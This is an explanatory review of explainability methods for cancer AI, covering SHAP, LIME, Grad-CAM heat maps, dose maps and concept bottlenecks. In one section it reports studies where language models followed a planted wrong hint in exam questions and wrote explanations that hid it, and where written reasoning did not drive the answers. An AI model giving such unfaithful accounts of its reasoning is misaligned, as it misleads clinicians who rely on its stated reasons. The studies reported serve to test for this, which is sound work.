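Rankings can also depend on technical settings that barely affect accuracy. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. The models differed in the strength of a penalty that keeps the weights small, and in how the data were split for training and testing. Average accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between strong and weak penalties. Yet the gene *HMGCS2* was among the 50 most important in 73 of 100 splits with a strong penalty and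 in none with a weak one. The gene *CCK* was among the top 50 in 2 splits with a strong penalty and in 87 with a weak one.

The disagreement arose even though logistic regression is a readable model. Several different sets of genes predicted the outcome about equally well, and the penalty determined which set a model used. A published list of "important genes" may therefore depend as much on the researcher's settings as on the cancer.

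Changing the type of model can have a similar effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models on 24 datasets from many fields, only in cases where two models predicted the same class. In 35.4% of comparisons, the SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Agreement was lowest between different types of model, such as trees and linear models. Some of the paired models may have predicted quite different risks, since predictions of 55% and 95% can both be classed as "high risk".

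The SHAP results and the nomogram from Wei and colleagues represent different models, so a doctor who used both could get similar risks for one patient but different reasons for them.

### LIME and disagreement between methods

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) is the best-known alternative to SHAP. It creates artificial patients by altering the real patient's values and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to these predictions, giving the most influence to the artificial patients closest to the real one. The weights in the simple model are the explanation. They may be misleading if the original model's predictions change abruptly near the patient, and they depend on how the software defines "close".

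LIME and SHAP can disagree even when both work correctly. If the four predictions in the worked example apply to patients with and without each finding, removing A from the patient who has both lowers the predicted risk by 25 points, and removing B lowers it by 20. A version of LIME that considered only the closest artificial patients would report those figures because it measures changes near the patient, whereas SHAP reports 17.5 and 12.5 because it divides the whole difference from the baseline between the two findings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median correlation between rankings was below 0.5, and argues that nobody should expect methods to agree when they calculate different things.

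Attribution methods agree in some studies of cancer data but not in others. Ladbury and colleagues describe a study of ten-year survival in breast cancer in which LIME and SHAP agreed in 95.4% of cases. But that study compared the methods one input at a time, which is an easier test than comparing how they rank all the inputs. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), LIME's ranking of risk factors for cervical cancer differed from another attribution method's.

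It is also unclear whether LIME or SHAP is more stable. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested both on a neural network and gave LIME a robustness score of 56 on a cancer dataset, but SHAP only 17. DeepLIFT, a method designed for neural networks, scored 98. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) used a different measure on random forests and support vector machines, and found SHAP generally more stable than LIME. The answer may depend on the type of model, the dataset and the definition of stability.

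SHAP can also give different explanations for the same prediction when it relies on sampling. Hwang and colleagues ran it repeatedly on the same model and case, using data on credit, income and diabetes. For one loan application, the top three factors in two runs were entirely different. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that SHAP can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, and Hwang and colleagues found large differences even when the model was confident. Exact calculation avoids sampling input sets, but the results still depend on the choice of comparison group.

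#### A large test on cancer genes

Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, tested six attribution methods on neural networks that predict survival from gene activity. They used 6,248 samples from 15 types of cancer and trained 50 networks for each type. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, did best overall. Permutation importance, which shuffles one input at a time and measures the loss of accuracy, did worst.

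The stability scores are easier to understand as numbers of shared genes. Each network had 2,000 genes as inputs, and Zuo and colleagues compared the 100 that each method ranked highest. Two random lists of 100 would share about five genes. The typical score for permutation importance corresponds to about seven. DeepSHAP's score for low-grade brain tumours, one of its better results, corresponds to about 44, so more than half of the top 100 genes still changed from one network to another.

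Zuo and colleagues also scored methods higher for finding genes that were linked to survival or listed in cancer databases, which measures plausibility more than faithfulness. If a network relied on irrelevant genes, a faithful method would report them and get a low score. The networks were fairly weak, with a median concordance index (a version of the AUC for survival times) of 0.622, so they may well have relied on some irrelevant genes.

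A similar caution applies to the lung cancer study by Rai and colleagues. They compared the top ten inputs for two models, one trained on equal numbers of people with and without cancer and the other on the original mix. For both LIME and SHAP, fewer than 10% of the inputs kept the same rank. Rai and colleagues see this as a weakness of the explanation methods. But the original training data contained only 82 people with lung cancer, compared with 6,730 in the balanced data, so the two models had probably learned different things, and faithful explanations of them should differ.

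### Reasons written by language models

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can give a diagnosis or suggest a treatment and explain it in ordinary sentences. An oncologist could paste in a pathology report and ask what to do next and why. The written explanation is much easier to read than a SHAP chart, but it is part of the model's output, whereas SHAP is a separate calculation performed on the model.

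A language model writes its reply in small pieces, each based on the question and everything it has written so far. If it writes its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought, that text can influence the answer. But the question also influences the answer directly, so the model might have given the same answer with different reasoning or none. If the model writes its reasons after the answer, that text cannot have influenced the answer.

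A rationale can be complete and medically correct without having caused the answer, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out. Researchers test for this by changing something and checking whether the answer and the reasons change with it.

#### Planting a wrong hint

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without help, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. The researchers then added a line to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer.

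ChatGPT chose the wrong option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two almost never did. This is strong evidence of unfaithful reasons, because the researchers knew what had changed the answers and could check whether the explanations mentioned it. Similarly, if a referral letter names the wrong suspected diagnosis, a model used in a clinic might repeat it and justify it entirely from the patient's symptoms.

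In another test, Afolabi and colleagues blanked out, one at a time, the parts of a question that matched the model's reasoning steps. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. This evidence is weaker, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who reached a diagnosis from five findings could often reach it from four, and would still be truthful in citing all five.

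#### Changing the patient

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details in exam questions, for example by swapping the patient's sex or replacing "mild" with "severe". They tested 14 models, mostly small ones with downloadable weights. For the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the written reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

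In one example, a question about preventing acute mountain sickness was changed to ask about chronic mountain sickness, but the model still discussed the acute form and gave the same answer.

An unchanged answer is not necessarily a mistake. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Good reasoning might also leave out a detail that makes no difference. But Xu, Gao and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed about the same when they corrupted the written steps or asked for an answer with no reasoning at all, which suggests that the answers depended little on the written reasoning. Larger models on harder problems may depend more on what they write.

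*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that clinical language models' reasoning was often less faithful when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. This may be because a model can answer a familiar question from memory, without needing the steps it writes down. If so, high accuracy is weak evidence that a model's reasons are faithful.

#### Evidence on the other side

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), which reaches a more favourable conclusion, scored ten models' diagnoses and reasoning against those of an expert panel, in 3,033 combinations of case and model. The two scores correlated at 0.85, so good diagnoses tended to come with good reasons, which is useful to a doctor. The paper takes this to rule out superficial pattern-matching, but a model that recognised a disease by pattern-matching could also write a textbook justification for it and score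 well on both. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the reasons produced the diagnoses.

None of these studies tested cancer treatment decisions, and newer models have replaced the three that Afolabi and colleagues used. Most of the direct tests of faithfulness used multiple-choice questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* identifies a lack of faithfulness tests that use free text and follow a patient over time, which cancer records usually require.

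### Checking the advice instead of the reasoning

A doctor can check whether a model's advice is sound without knowing how the model arrived at it. Some software makes the check easier by searching guidelines and the patient's record, giving the relevant passages to the language model, and prompting it to cite a passage for each claim.

Suppose a model recommends a shorter course of chemotherapy for the invented patient with colon cancer. It cites a guideline that allows this for lower-risk stage III tumours, and a pathology report that describes how deeply her tumour had grown. Her oncologist can check both documents. If the report describes a deeper tumour than the guideline allows, the advice is wrong, however the model reached it. A SHAP chart could show that tumour depth influenced a prediction, but not whether the treatment follows the guideline.

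Even with citations, a model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. The model could produce an answer first and then cite only passages that support it, leaving out evidence against it. It could also cite a real document that does not support the claim, or an outdated edition of a guideline. The oncologist therefore has to read the cited passages, confirm that they apply to the patient, and check for important omissions, such as kidney disease that rules out a drug.

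Checking a model's written reasons against documents takes time and works only for claims that documents cover. An oncologist can check a guideline to see which treatments suit a given stage of cancer, but can't look up whether one patient's risk of recurrence is 37%. To judge that number, the oncologist still needs evidence that the model is well calibrated for similar patients.

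## What convolutional networks show a doctor: scores, outlines, dose maps and heat maps

An outline of a tumour on a scan is easier to check than a predicted risk of 37%, because anyone who can read the scan can see whether the line is in the right place. This may be what Banegas-Luna and colleagues meant when they wrote that image processing with CNNs "makes some models easier to understand than raw numerical results". They also list CNNs, decision trees and Bayesian networks among the methods whose graphical output helps doctors interpret a patient's chances of survival.

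The claim is true of some CNNs, but only because of the kind of output they produce. Many CNNs take an image and return a number, which is no easier to interpret than one calculated from blood tests.

### From pixels to a score or an outline

A computer stores a black-and-white scan as a grid of brightness values. A CNN slides small filters across this grid. Each filter is a grid of weights, often three by three. At every position, the network multiplies each weight by the brightness value beneath it and adds up the results.

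Suppose a 3 × 3 filter has −1 in each square of its left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right. Where the scan has a brightness of 10 under the left column and 200 under the right, the sum is 3 × 200 − 3 × 10 = 570. Where the scan is evenly grey, the sum is 0. The filter therefore responds to edges that go from dark to light, left to right. Most networks then replace negative sums with 0, so this filter gives no response to edges that go from light to dark.

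The sums form a new grid, called a feature map. The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps. Every few layers, the network shrinks the maps, for example by keeping only the largest of every four neighbouring values. Values in the later maps depend on larger areas of the scan and can respond to textures and shapes as well as edges. Training, rather than a human designer, sets the filters' weights by adjusting them until the network's outputs match the correct answers for past patients.

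A classifier reduces the last feature maps to one number for each class. It might average each map, multiply each average by a weight, and convert the sum into a probability, much as logistic regression does. The doctor sees a result such as "malignant, 0.91". DeepSurvNet, one of the survey's examples, takes microscope images of brain tumours and returns one of four survival groups. The survey marks it "yes" for considering non-expert readers, but a survival group doesn't show what in the image led to it.

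A segmentation network returns a value for every pixel, such as the probability that the pixel belongs to a tumour, and software draws an outline around the pixels above a cut-off. The best-known design, U-Net, shrinks the image to relate its distant parts, then enlarges the result to the original size. It also copies fine detail from the shrinking half of the network to the enlarging half to keep edges sharp.

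A doctor can compare the outline with the anatomy but cannot tell how the network drew it, just as a doctor cannot tell how a network calculated a score. In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, Costa da Silva (2026) trained three classifiers to find breast cancer in lymph nodes, the smallest of which has 12,233,232 adjustable weights.

### Dose maps

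The survey's remark about CNNs comes at the end of its passage on drug doses and drug combinations. The medical images in that passage all concern radiotherapy. A radiotherapy plan has to give the tumour a high dose while sparing the organs around it, which for prostate cancer are mainly the bladder and rectum. A dose map divides the patient's body into small blocks and shows the dose in each, usually as colours laid over a CT scan.

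Planners also use curves that show how much of an organ receives at least a given dose. A curve might show that a tenth of the rectum receives more than 50 gray (Gy, the unit of dose), but not which tenth. *A Review on Application of Deep Learning Algorithms in External Beam Radiotherapy* (2020) describes predicting the full dose map as an improvement over predicting only the curves, because planners can then adjust the dose block by block.

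Only one of the three CNN entries in the survey's table for this task is about cancer. *A feasibility study for predicting optimal radiation therapy dose distributions* (Nguyen, Long and colleagues, 2019) adapted a U-Net to predict dose maps for prostate cancer. The network receives outlines of the target, bladder, rectum, body and both hip joints, but not the scan. It shrinks each slice from 256 × 256 pixels to 4 × 4, so that its filters can relate the tumour to the edge of the body, and then builds the dose map at full size.

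Nguyen and colleagues used plans from 88 patients and kept eight for the final test. They compared the regions that received at least a given dose in the predicted and actual plans. The average overlap was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. The average error in the mean dose to the bladder was 4.2% of the prescribed dose, or about 2.5 Gy for a prescription of 60 Gy.

A doctor could see on such a map whether a high dose extends into the rectum, but not why the network predicted that compromise. The doctor also could not ask for a different one, because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, their network cannot produce one plan that spares the rectum and another that spares the bladder for the same patient. Newer networks use more information. The network in *Deep learning‐based dose prediction for stereotactic prostate cancer radiotherapy with CyberKnife* (Magga, Korkalainen and colleagues, 2026)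 uses CT images and distances from the target as well as the outlines. The study used data on 462 patients.

Banegas-Luna and colleagues mark all three CNN entries in this table "no" for considering non-expert readers. Two are the general computer-vision papers that used everyday photographs, so only the third, the dose map network, fits the claim. Across all six tables, they mark "yes" for only two of the eight entries that used CNNs on images.

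#### Dose maps in a working hospital

The best evidence that doctors can judge machine-made dose maps comes from a random forest, not a CNN. McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues used one to plan prostate radiotherapy at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto (*Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment*, 2021). The model finds the most similar patients among 99 whom the hospital had already treated and infers the new plan from theirs, according to UHN, the centre's parent organisation (*AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it*, 2021).

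Doctors compared a machine-made plan with a human-made one for each patient, without knowing which was which. Fifty of the patients had already been treated. The other 50 were about to start treatment and received the plan the doctor chose.

| | Patients already treated | Patients about to start |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine-made plan chosen over the human one | 83% | 61% |

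The model also cut the median time for the whole planning process from 118 hours to 47. According to UHN, the hospital later used machine-made plans for most of its prostate patients. Two of the researchers receive royalties from RaySearch, which sells planning software.

It is not clear why doctors chose fewer machine-made plans when the choice affected treatment. They did not know which plan was which, so a general distrust of machines could explain the drop only if they could recognise the machine's plans. They may have examined the plans more carefully or given small differences more weight. The two groups also contained different patients, although they were similar in age and disease. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that even blinded tests on past cases may not show how doctors will respond to a model in practice.

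A random forest of this kind is as hard to interpret as a CNN, but doctors could accept or reject its plans because they could see where the dose would go. Whether doctors can judge an output this way depends on its form much more than on the type of model. They can't do the same with a risk score from a CNN.

#### What a doctor can miss on a dose map

Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues in Heidelberg have since tested a system that automates the whole of prostate radiotherapy planning from a CT scan (*Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, 2026). One model outlined the prostate and nearby organs, and another predicted the dose. Software then searched for machine settings that would reproduce the predicted dose. The process took about 9 minutes, compared with 87 for the usual one.

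Doctors who did not know where each plan came from found 19 of the 22 automated plans acceptable (86%), compared with 21 of the conventional ones (95%). They preferred the conventional plan for 11 patients and the automated plan for four. They judged the plans equivalent for six patients and rejected both for one.

Most of the faults they found were visible in the outlines. Some automated targets stopped too soon at the lower end of the prostate, and in three patients the target overlapped with a nearby organ. The automated targets had a median volume of 54 cm³, compared with 68 cm³ for those drawn by doctors. A smaller target is not necessarily worse, but the doctors could also use MRI scans for 10 patients and PET scans for five, whereas the automated system used only CT.

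Yet the doctors rated target coverage as "good" in all 22 automated plans and only 19 conventional ones. Each plan came with its own outlines, so a plan could cover its target perfectly and still miss part of the prostate. A doctor who checked only whether the colours filled the outline would not notice the missed part. Neugebauer and colleagues recommend checking the outlines first, and the dose only if the outlines are acceptable.

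### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

A classifier produces no outline or dose map to inspect, so researchers often add a heat map. Heat maps were the most common kind of explanation in the cancer imaging studies that Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed. *Automated leukemia detection from microscopic images using deep transfer learning* (2026) makes the typical claim that clinicians can use these maps to verify that a model relies on abnormal cells and not on "irrelevant background artifacts".

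The method in that study was Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for many types of CNN. It starts from the feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer. For each map, it calculates how much the score for a class, such as "malignant", would change if the values in the map rose slightly. The average of these changes is the map's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ,ᵢⱼ

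Here y is the score before its conversion to a probability, Aₖ,ᵢⱼ is the value in row i and column j of feature map k, and Z is the number of squares in the map. Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with 0, a step known as ReLU:

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose a tiny network has two final feature maps, each two squares by two. It doubles the average of map 1, subtracts double the average of map 2, and treats the result as the score for "malignant". Raising any one value in map 1 by 1 raises its average by a quarter and the score by 0.5, so the weight of map 1 is 0.5. The weight of map 2 is −0.5. For one patient, the calculation looks like this:

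| Square | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted total | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 6 | −3 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted totals add up to −1, the patient's score, which corresponds to a 27% probability of cancer. The heat map shows only one bright square, at the top left. The bottom left is blank, although it had the strongest influence on the result and counted against cancer. The top right, where signs for and against cancer cancelled out, and the bottom right, where the network found nothing, are equally blank.

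Selvaraju and colleagues deliberately dropped the negative totals. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, regions that count against "cat" probably belong to the dog, and including them made the maps worse at locating the cat. But a doctor deciding whether a lump is cancer needs the evidence for and against. One remedy is a second map for "benign", which in this example would highlight the bottom left.

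Colours can also mislead because software often rescales each map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour. A weak response in one patient can then look as red as a strong response in another.

#### How precise the maps are

A Grad-CAM map is also much coarser than it looks. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues discuss, the last feature maps measure 14 × 14 squares. Software then stretches and smooths the result to cover the whole image. If a chest X-ray is 35 cm across, each square is 2.5 cm wide, so a 1 cm nodule would be smaller than one square.

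Selvaraju and colleagues measured how well the heat maps located objects in everyday photographs. The network identified the main object correctly in 69.6% of images, and in 43.5% of images a box drawn from the heat map was also in the right place. The box was therefore wrong in more than a third of the images where the network identified the object correctly. The other methods they tested on the same network located objects less accurately.

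They also offered a sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse map by a detailed one from a method called Guided Backpropagation. The combined map shows a cat's stripes as well as its position.

#### Attention maps

Some newer models produce a map as part of their calculations. They divide an image into patches and combine information from them using "attention" weights, which set how much each patch contributes. This suits pathology, where one slide can contain tens of thousands of patches. Costa da Silva describes the attention maps of one such model, TransMIL, as "a form of inherent interpretability".

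Attention weights can mislead in much the same way as Grad-CAM. Suppose a simple model gives one patch an attention weight of 0.7 and a cancer score of −1, and a second patch a weight of 0.3 and a score of 4. The slide's score is 0.7 × −1 + 0.3 × 4 = 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% probability of cancer. The attention map is brightest over the first patch, although that patch lowered the slide's score and the second patch made it positive.

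### Whether the maps depend on the network

In 2018, Google researchers found that some popular heat maps barely depended on the network they were supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so an explanation of the network should change too.

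Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however much of it they randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, the sharper and more attractive version of Grad-CAM, therefore failed the test. With some other methods, a bird in the photograph was still recognisable in the map after the researchers had randomised many layers. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces strikingly similar pictures.

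Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images, but it does no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, as a sensible explanation might. As a medical comparison, they note that if a heat map stays the same after diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

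*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the correct answer, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed the test. The results may differ because, in a picture of a single object, the object's outline dominates the map whether or not the network has learned anything. The method may therefore be more useful than it seemed in 2018, but a radiologist cannot tell which situation applies to a given scan.

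Researchers still use the randomisation test, and sometimes read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that its maps changed a great deal after randomisation, and suggests that the highlighted regions are therefore "indeed what the model sees". Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the network in some way. Even a method that turned the network's weights into a meaningless pattern would pass, because the pattern would change with the weights. Failing the test, however, is good evidence against a method.

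### Whether the maps mark the right place

Saporta, Gui and colleagues, in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), compared how well heat maps and radiologists located abnormalities. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, reports that they tested seven heat-map methods on ten common findings, and that all seven consistently did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complex shapes, as expected given how coarse its maps are. It located findings better when the network's confidence was higher.

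One common measure for heat maps is the hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's brightest point falls inside the outline an expert drew. *MedicalPatchNet* used it in 2026. The test is lenient for large findings such as an enlarged heart, which takes up so much of a chest X-ray that a point near the middle of the image will often land on it by luck.

Poor location scores for heat maps are also hard to interpret. If a map highlights the corner of an X-ray instead of the diseased lung, it may misrepresent what the network used, or the network may have used something in the corner. Overlap with an expert's outline therefore measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

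If a doctor mainly wants to know where the abnormality is, a network trained to outline it is a better choice. *Accurate auto-labeling of chest X-ray images based on quantitative similarity* quotes an earlier paper on heat maps that recommended "detection or segmentation models" for this purpose. Training corrects such a network whenever its outline is wrong, whereas an ordinary classifier is trained only to give the right label.

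### A comparison on cancer slides

Costa da Silva measured both location and faithfulness on small patches of microscope slides of lymph nodes from patients with breast cancer. Pathologists had outlined the cancer in 2,847 of the patches. The location score is the area that the heat map and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover together. If the heat map and outline are the same size, a score of 0.52 means that about 68% of each lies inside the other.

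Costa da Silva tested each method's faithfulness by replacing the pixels it ranked highest, a few at a time, with the image's average colour. The faithfulness score is the average fall in the predicted probability of cancer.

| Method | Location (0 to 1) | Faithfulness | Seconds per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three versions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
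| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The location scores are for the most accurate of the three networks, and the faithfulness scores are averages over all three. GradCAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM that weights each pixel separately, agreed most closely with the pathologists, while SHAP scored best on faithfulness. Grad-CAM came last on both. SHAP is much slower than GradCAM++. A slide can contain 10,000 to 50,000 patches, and explaining all of them on the study's hardware would take 39 to 197 hours with SHAP, compared with 10 to 50 minutes with GradCAM++.

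The order of the methods is less certain than it looks in the table. The 95% ranges around the location scores for GradCAM++ and SHAP are far apart, but the study also reports no significant difference in a direct comparison (p = 0.12). Those two results are hard to reconcile with thousands of patches. The faithfulness test shares a weakness with SHAP because it runs the network on unrealistic inputs, in this case patches partly covered with flat colour.

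The scores also lack a baseline, because the study compares the methods with one another but not with random maps. Some patches are entirely cancer, and a map that highlighted any half of such a patch would score 0.5. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) included random maps as a control, mixing ten of them with the real ones shown to radiologists.

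Costa da Silva measured location only in patches that the network had correctly classified as cancer. These scores therefore do not show what the maps look like when the network is wrong, which is when doctors most need a warning.

### Shortcuts: ink, hospital marks and stains

A network can get the right answers by relying on something that happens to accompany a disease in the training images, rather than on the disease itself. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The pneumonia network in the first section did this when it relied on marks specific to particular hospitals.

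Ink is another possible shortcut in skin photographs, because doctors sometimes draw on the skin beside a suspicious mole. Suppose a clinic has photographs of 100 melanomas and 900 other moles, and ink appears in 80 of the melanoma photographs and 90 of the others. Ink alone then separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.85. A network that had learned only to detect ink would do fairly well in tests at that clinic, but would be useless at a clinic where nobody draws on patients.

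A heat map could reveal this. If the brightest area is a line of ink a few centimetres from the mole, a dermatologist has good reason to distrust the score. But if the ink forms a tight circle around the mole, a coarse map will highlight both, and the dermatologist may assume that the network relied on the mole. The map may also fail when there is no ink. The network might classify a melanoma as benign because nobody had marked it, and a heat map cannot highlight missing ink.

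A heat map shows which part of an image a network used, but not which property of the tissue, so it cannot reveal a shortcut that lies in the same place as the disease. For example, laboratories stain tissue slightly differently, and a hospital with darker slides might also treat more advanced cancers. A network might then use the darkness of the cell nuclei instead of their shape. Whichever it used, the map would highlight the nuclei in the tumour and agree well with a pathologist's outline.

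Costa da Silva is more optimistic. The more accurate networks produced heat maps that agreed better with the pathologists (a correlation of 0.81), which Costa da Silva treats as indirect evidence that the networks had not relied on misleading cues. The correlation is based on 15 combinations of method and network, but there were only three networks, so it is weak evidence about networks in general. It also doesn't rule out that the networks relied on a misleading cue inside the tumour, such as the stain. The slides came from two Dutch hospitals, and Costa da Silva did not standardise their colours before training, but acknowledges that differences in staining could change the heat maps even where the tissue is the same.

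A more direct way to look for a shortcut is to change the image and run the network again. If erasing the ink lowers a mole's predicted risk of melanoma from 90% to 20%, the ink accounted for most of the score, whatever the heat map highlighted. Researchers can similarly recolour slides to imitate another laboratory's stain. These tests work only for shortcuts that someone has thought of. Testing the network at hospitals with different equipment and practices can reveal others, although a drop in accuracy there will not identify the cause.

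## Image models built to give their reasons

Some researchers design networks that compute their results from something a doctor can read, such as a list of findings, a comparison with past cases or a single measurement. Such designs are rare. Of the 371 cancer imaging studies that Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed, seven used approaches based on concepts, prototypes or causal models.

### Concept bottlenecks

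In a concept bottleneck model, a network first estimates from the image whether named findings, such as an irregular margin, are present. A second, usually much simpler model then computes the diagnosis from those estimates alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as f(g(x)), where x is the image, g turns it into findings and f turns the findings into a diagnosis.

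In an invented example, the image shows a breast mass, and the second step is a logistic regression that starts from −3:

| Finding | Weight | Network's estimate | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular margin | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Irregular shape | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| High density | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The sum is 1.4, which corresponds to an 80% risk of cancer. The radiologist notices that a blood vessel crosses the edge of the mass and makes a smooth margin look irregular. She changes the first estimate from 0.9 to 0, which lowers the sum to −1.3 and the risk to 21%. If the software classifies any risk above 50% as malignant, the diagnosis is now benign. A heat map might have shown her that the network relied on the edge of the mass, but she could not have used it to enter the correction.

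Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays, using ten findings to predict the severity of arthritis. The typical error was 0.42 grades, compared with 0.44 for a standard network. Accuracy improved further when they corrected some of the model's mistaken findings. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from doctors working with the model. Arthritis is also a favourable case because radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade, whereas in cancer a pathologist decides whether a tumour is malignant, and the findings on a scan may leave out much of what matters.

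### Bottlenecks on large pretrained models

Recent versions start from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on many images for general use. Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026), in *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, left two such models for CT scans unchanged and trained simple formulas to convert each model's output into eight findings that radiologists use to describe lung nodules, such as lobulation (a lumpy outline) and spiculation (spikes at the edge). A readable model then combined these findings with the nodule's size to predict malignancy.

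Both versions had an AUC of 0.86 on 581 nodules from the same source as the training data, and AUCs of 0.72 and 0.73 on 2,487 nodules from another centre. Nodule size alone gave AUCs of 0.86 and 0.73 on the same two sets, so the eight findings added almost nothing to discrimination. Unconstrained classifiers that used the foundation models' output directly did worse at the second centre, with AUCs of 0.60 and 0.67. But they did not receive nodule size as a separate input, so the comparison is weak evidence that a bottleneck improves accuracy.

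The findings were also unreliable. Estimates from the better foundation model accounted for 24% of the variation in radiologists' ratings of how conspicuous a nodule was, 15% for lobulation and almost none for calcification or roundness. Inconsistent ratings may explain some of the shortfall. On the nodules used for training, the same model seemed to account for up to 98% of the variation, so a developer who checked only those would have thought the findings nearly perfect.

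A radiologist could edit any of the eight findings, but the edits would seldom change the predicted risk much. Changing lobulation from a low value to a high one raised the predicted risk by an average of 4 percentage points in one version and 7 in the other, and no other finding had a larger effect.

*Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairer comparison with an unconstrained network. Both models used CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. On breast ultrasound, the AUC was 0.918 with the bottleneck and 0.935 without it. On mammography, the AUCs were 0.818 and 0.824.

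Their preferred model, MedCBR, scored higher still, at 0.942 and 0.840, but it has no bottleneck. It predicts the diagnosis and the findings separately from the same image features. A language model then uses both, along with a clinical guideline, to write a post hoc explanation. It is instructed to interpret how each finding contributes to the decision, although MedCBR does not use the findings to predict the diagnosis. If a radiologist corrected the margin, the wording might change but the predicted risk would not.

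### Concept leakage

Even a true bottleneck can mislead, because the estimate for a named finding may carry hidden information about the diagnosis. Researchers call this concept leakage.

Suppose 100 masses all have irregular margins and half are malignant. Knowing that a margin is irregular does not help to separate them. But if the network's estimate for "irregular margin" is 0.95 for each malignant mass and 0.85 for each benign one, the second step can sort them perfectly with a cut-off of 0.9. A radiologist would agree with every estimate, since all the margins are irregular. The stated reason would be the margin, even though the sorting depends on whatever in the image made the estimates differ.

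*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the diagnosis, c is the yes-or-no finding, ĉ is the network's estimate of that finding, and H is the remaining uncertainty. In the example, knowing the finding leaves one bit of uncertainty about the diagnosis and knowing the estimate leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

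Leakage also makes a radiologist's corrections unreliable. If she confirms an irregular margin in a benign mass by changing the model's score from 0.85 to 1, the estimate crosses the cut-off and the diagnosis changes to malignant, even though she agreed with the model about the margin.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that good accuracy does not rule out leakage. One test is to predict the diagnosis using only findings that should be irrelevant to it. If the prediction is still good, the model's values for those findings contain other information about the diagnosis.

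According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), leakage arises when the second step receives probabilities, so the simplest remedy is to round every estimate to yes or no. But rounding also discards real uncertainty, because 0.51 then counts the same as 0.99. Another option is to train the second step on experts' labels, so that it never learns to exploit the network's estimates. When Koh and colleagues did this with knee X-rays, the error was 0.435 grades, still about the same as the standard network's.

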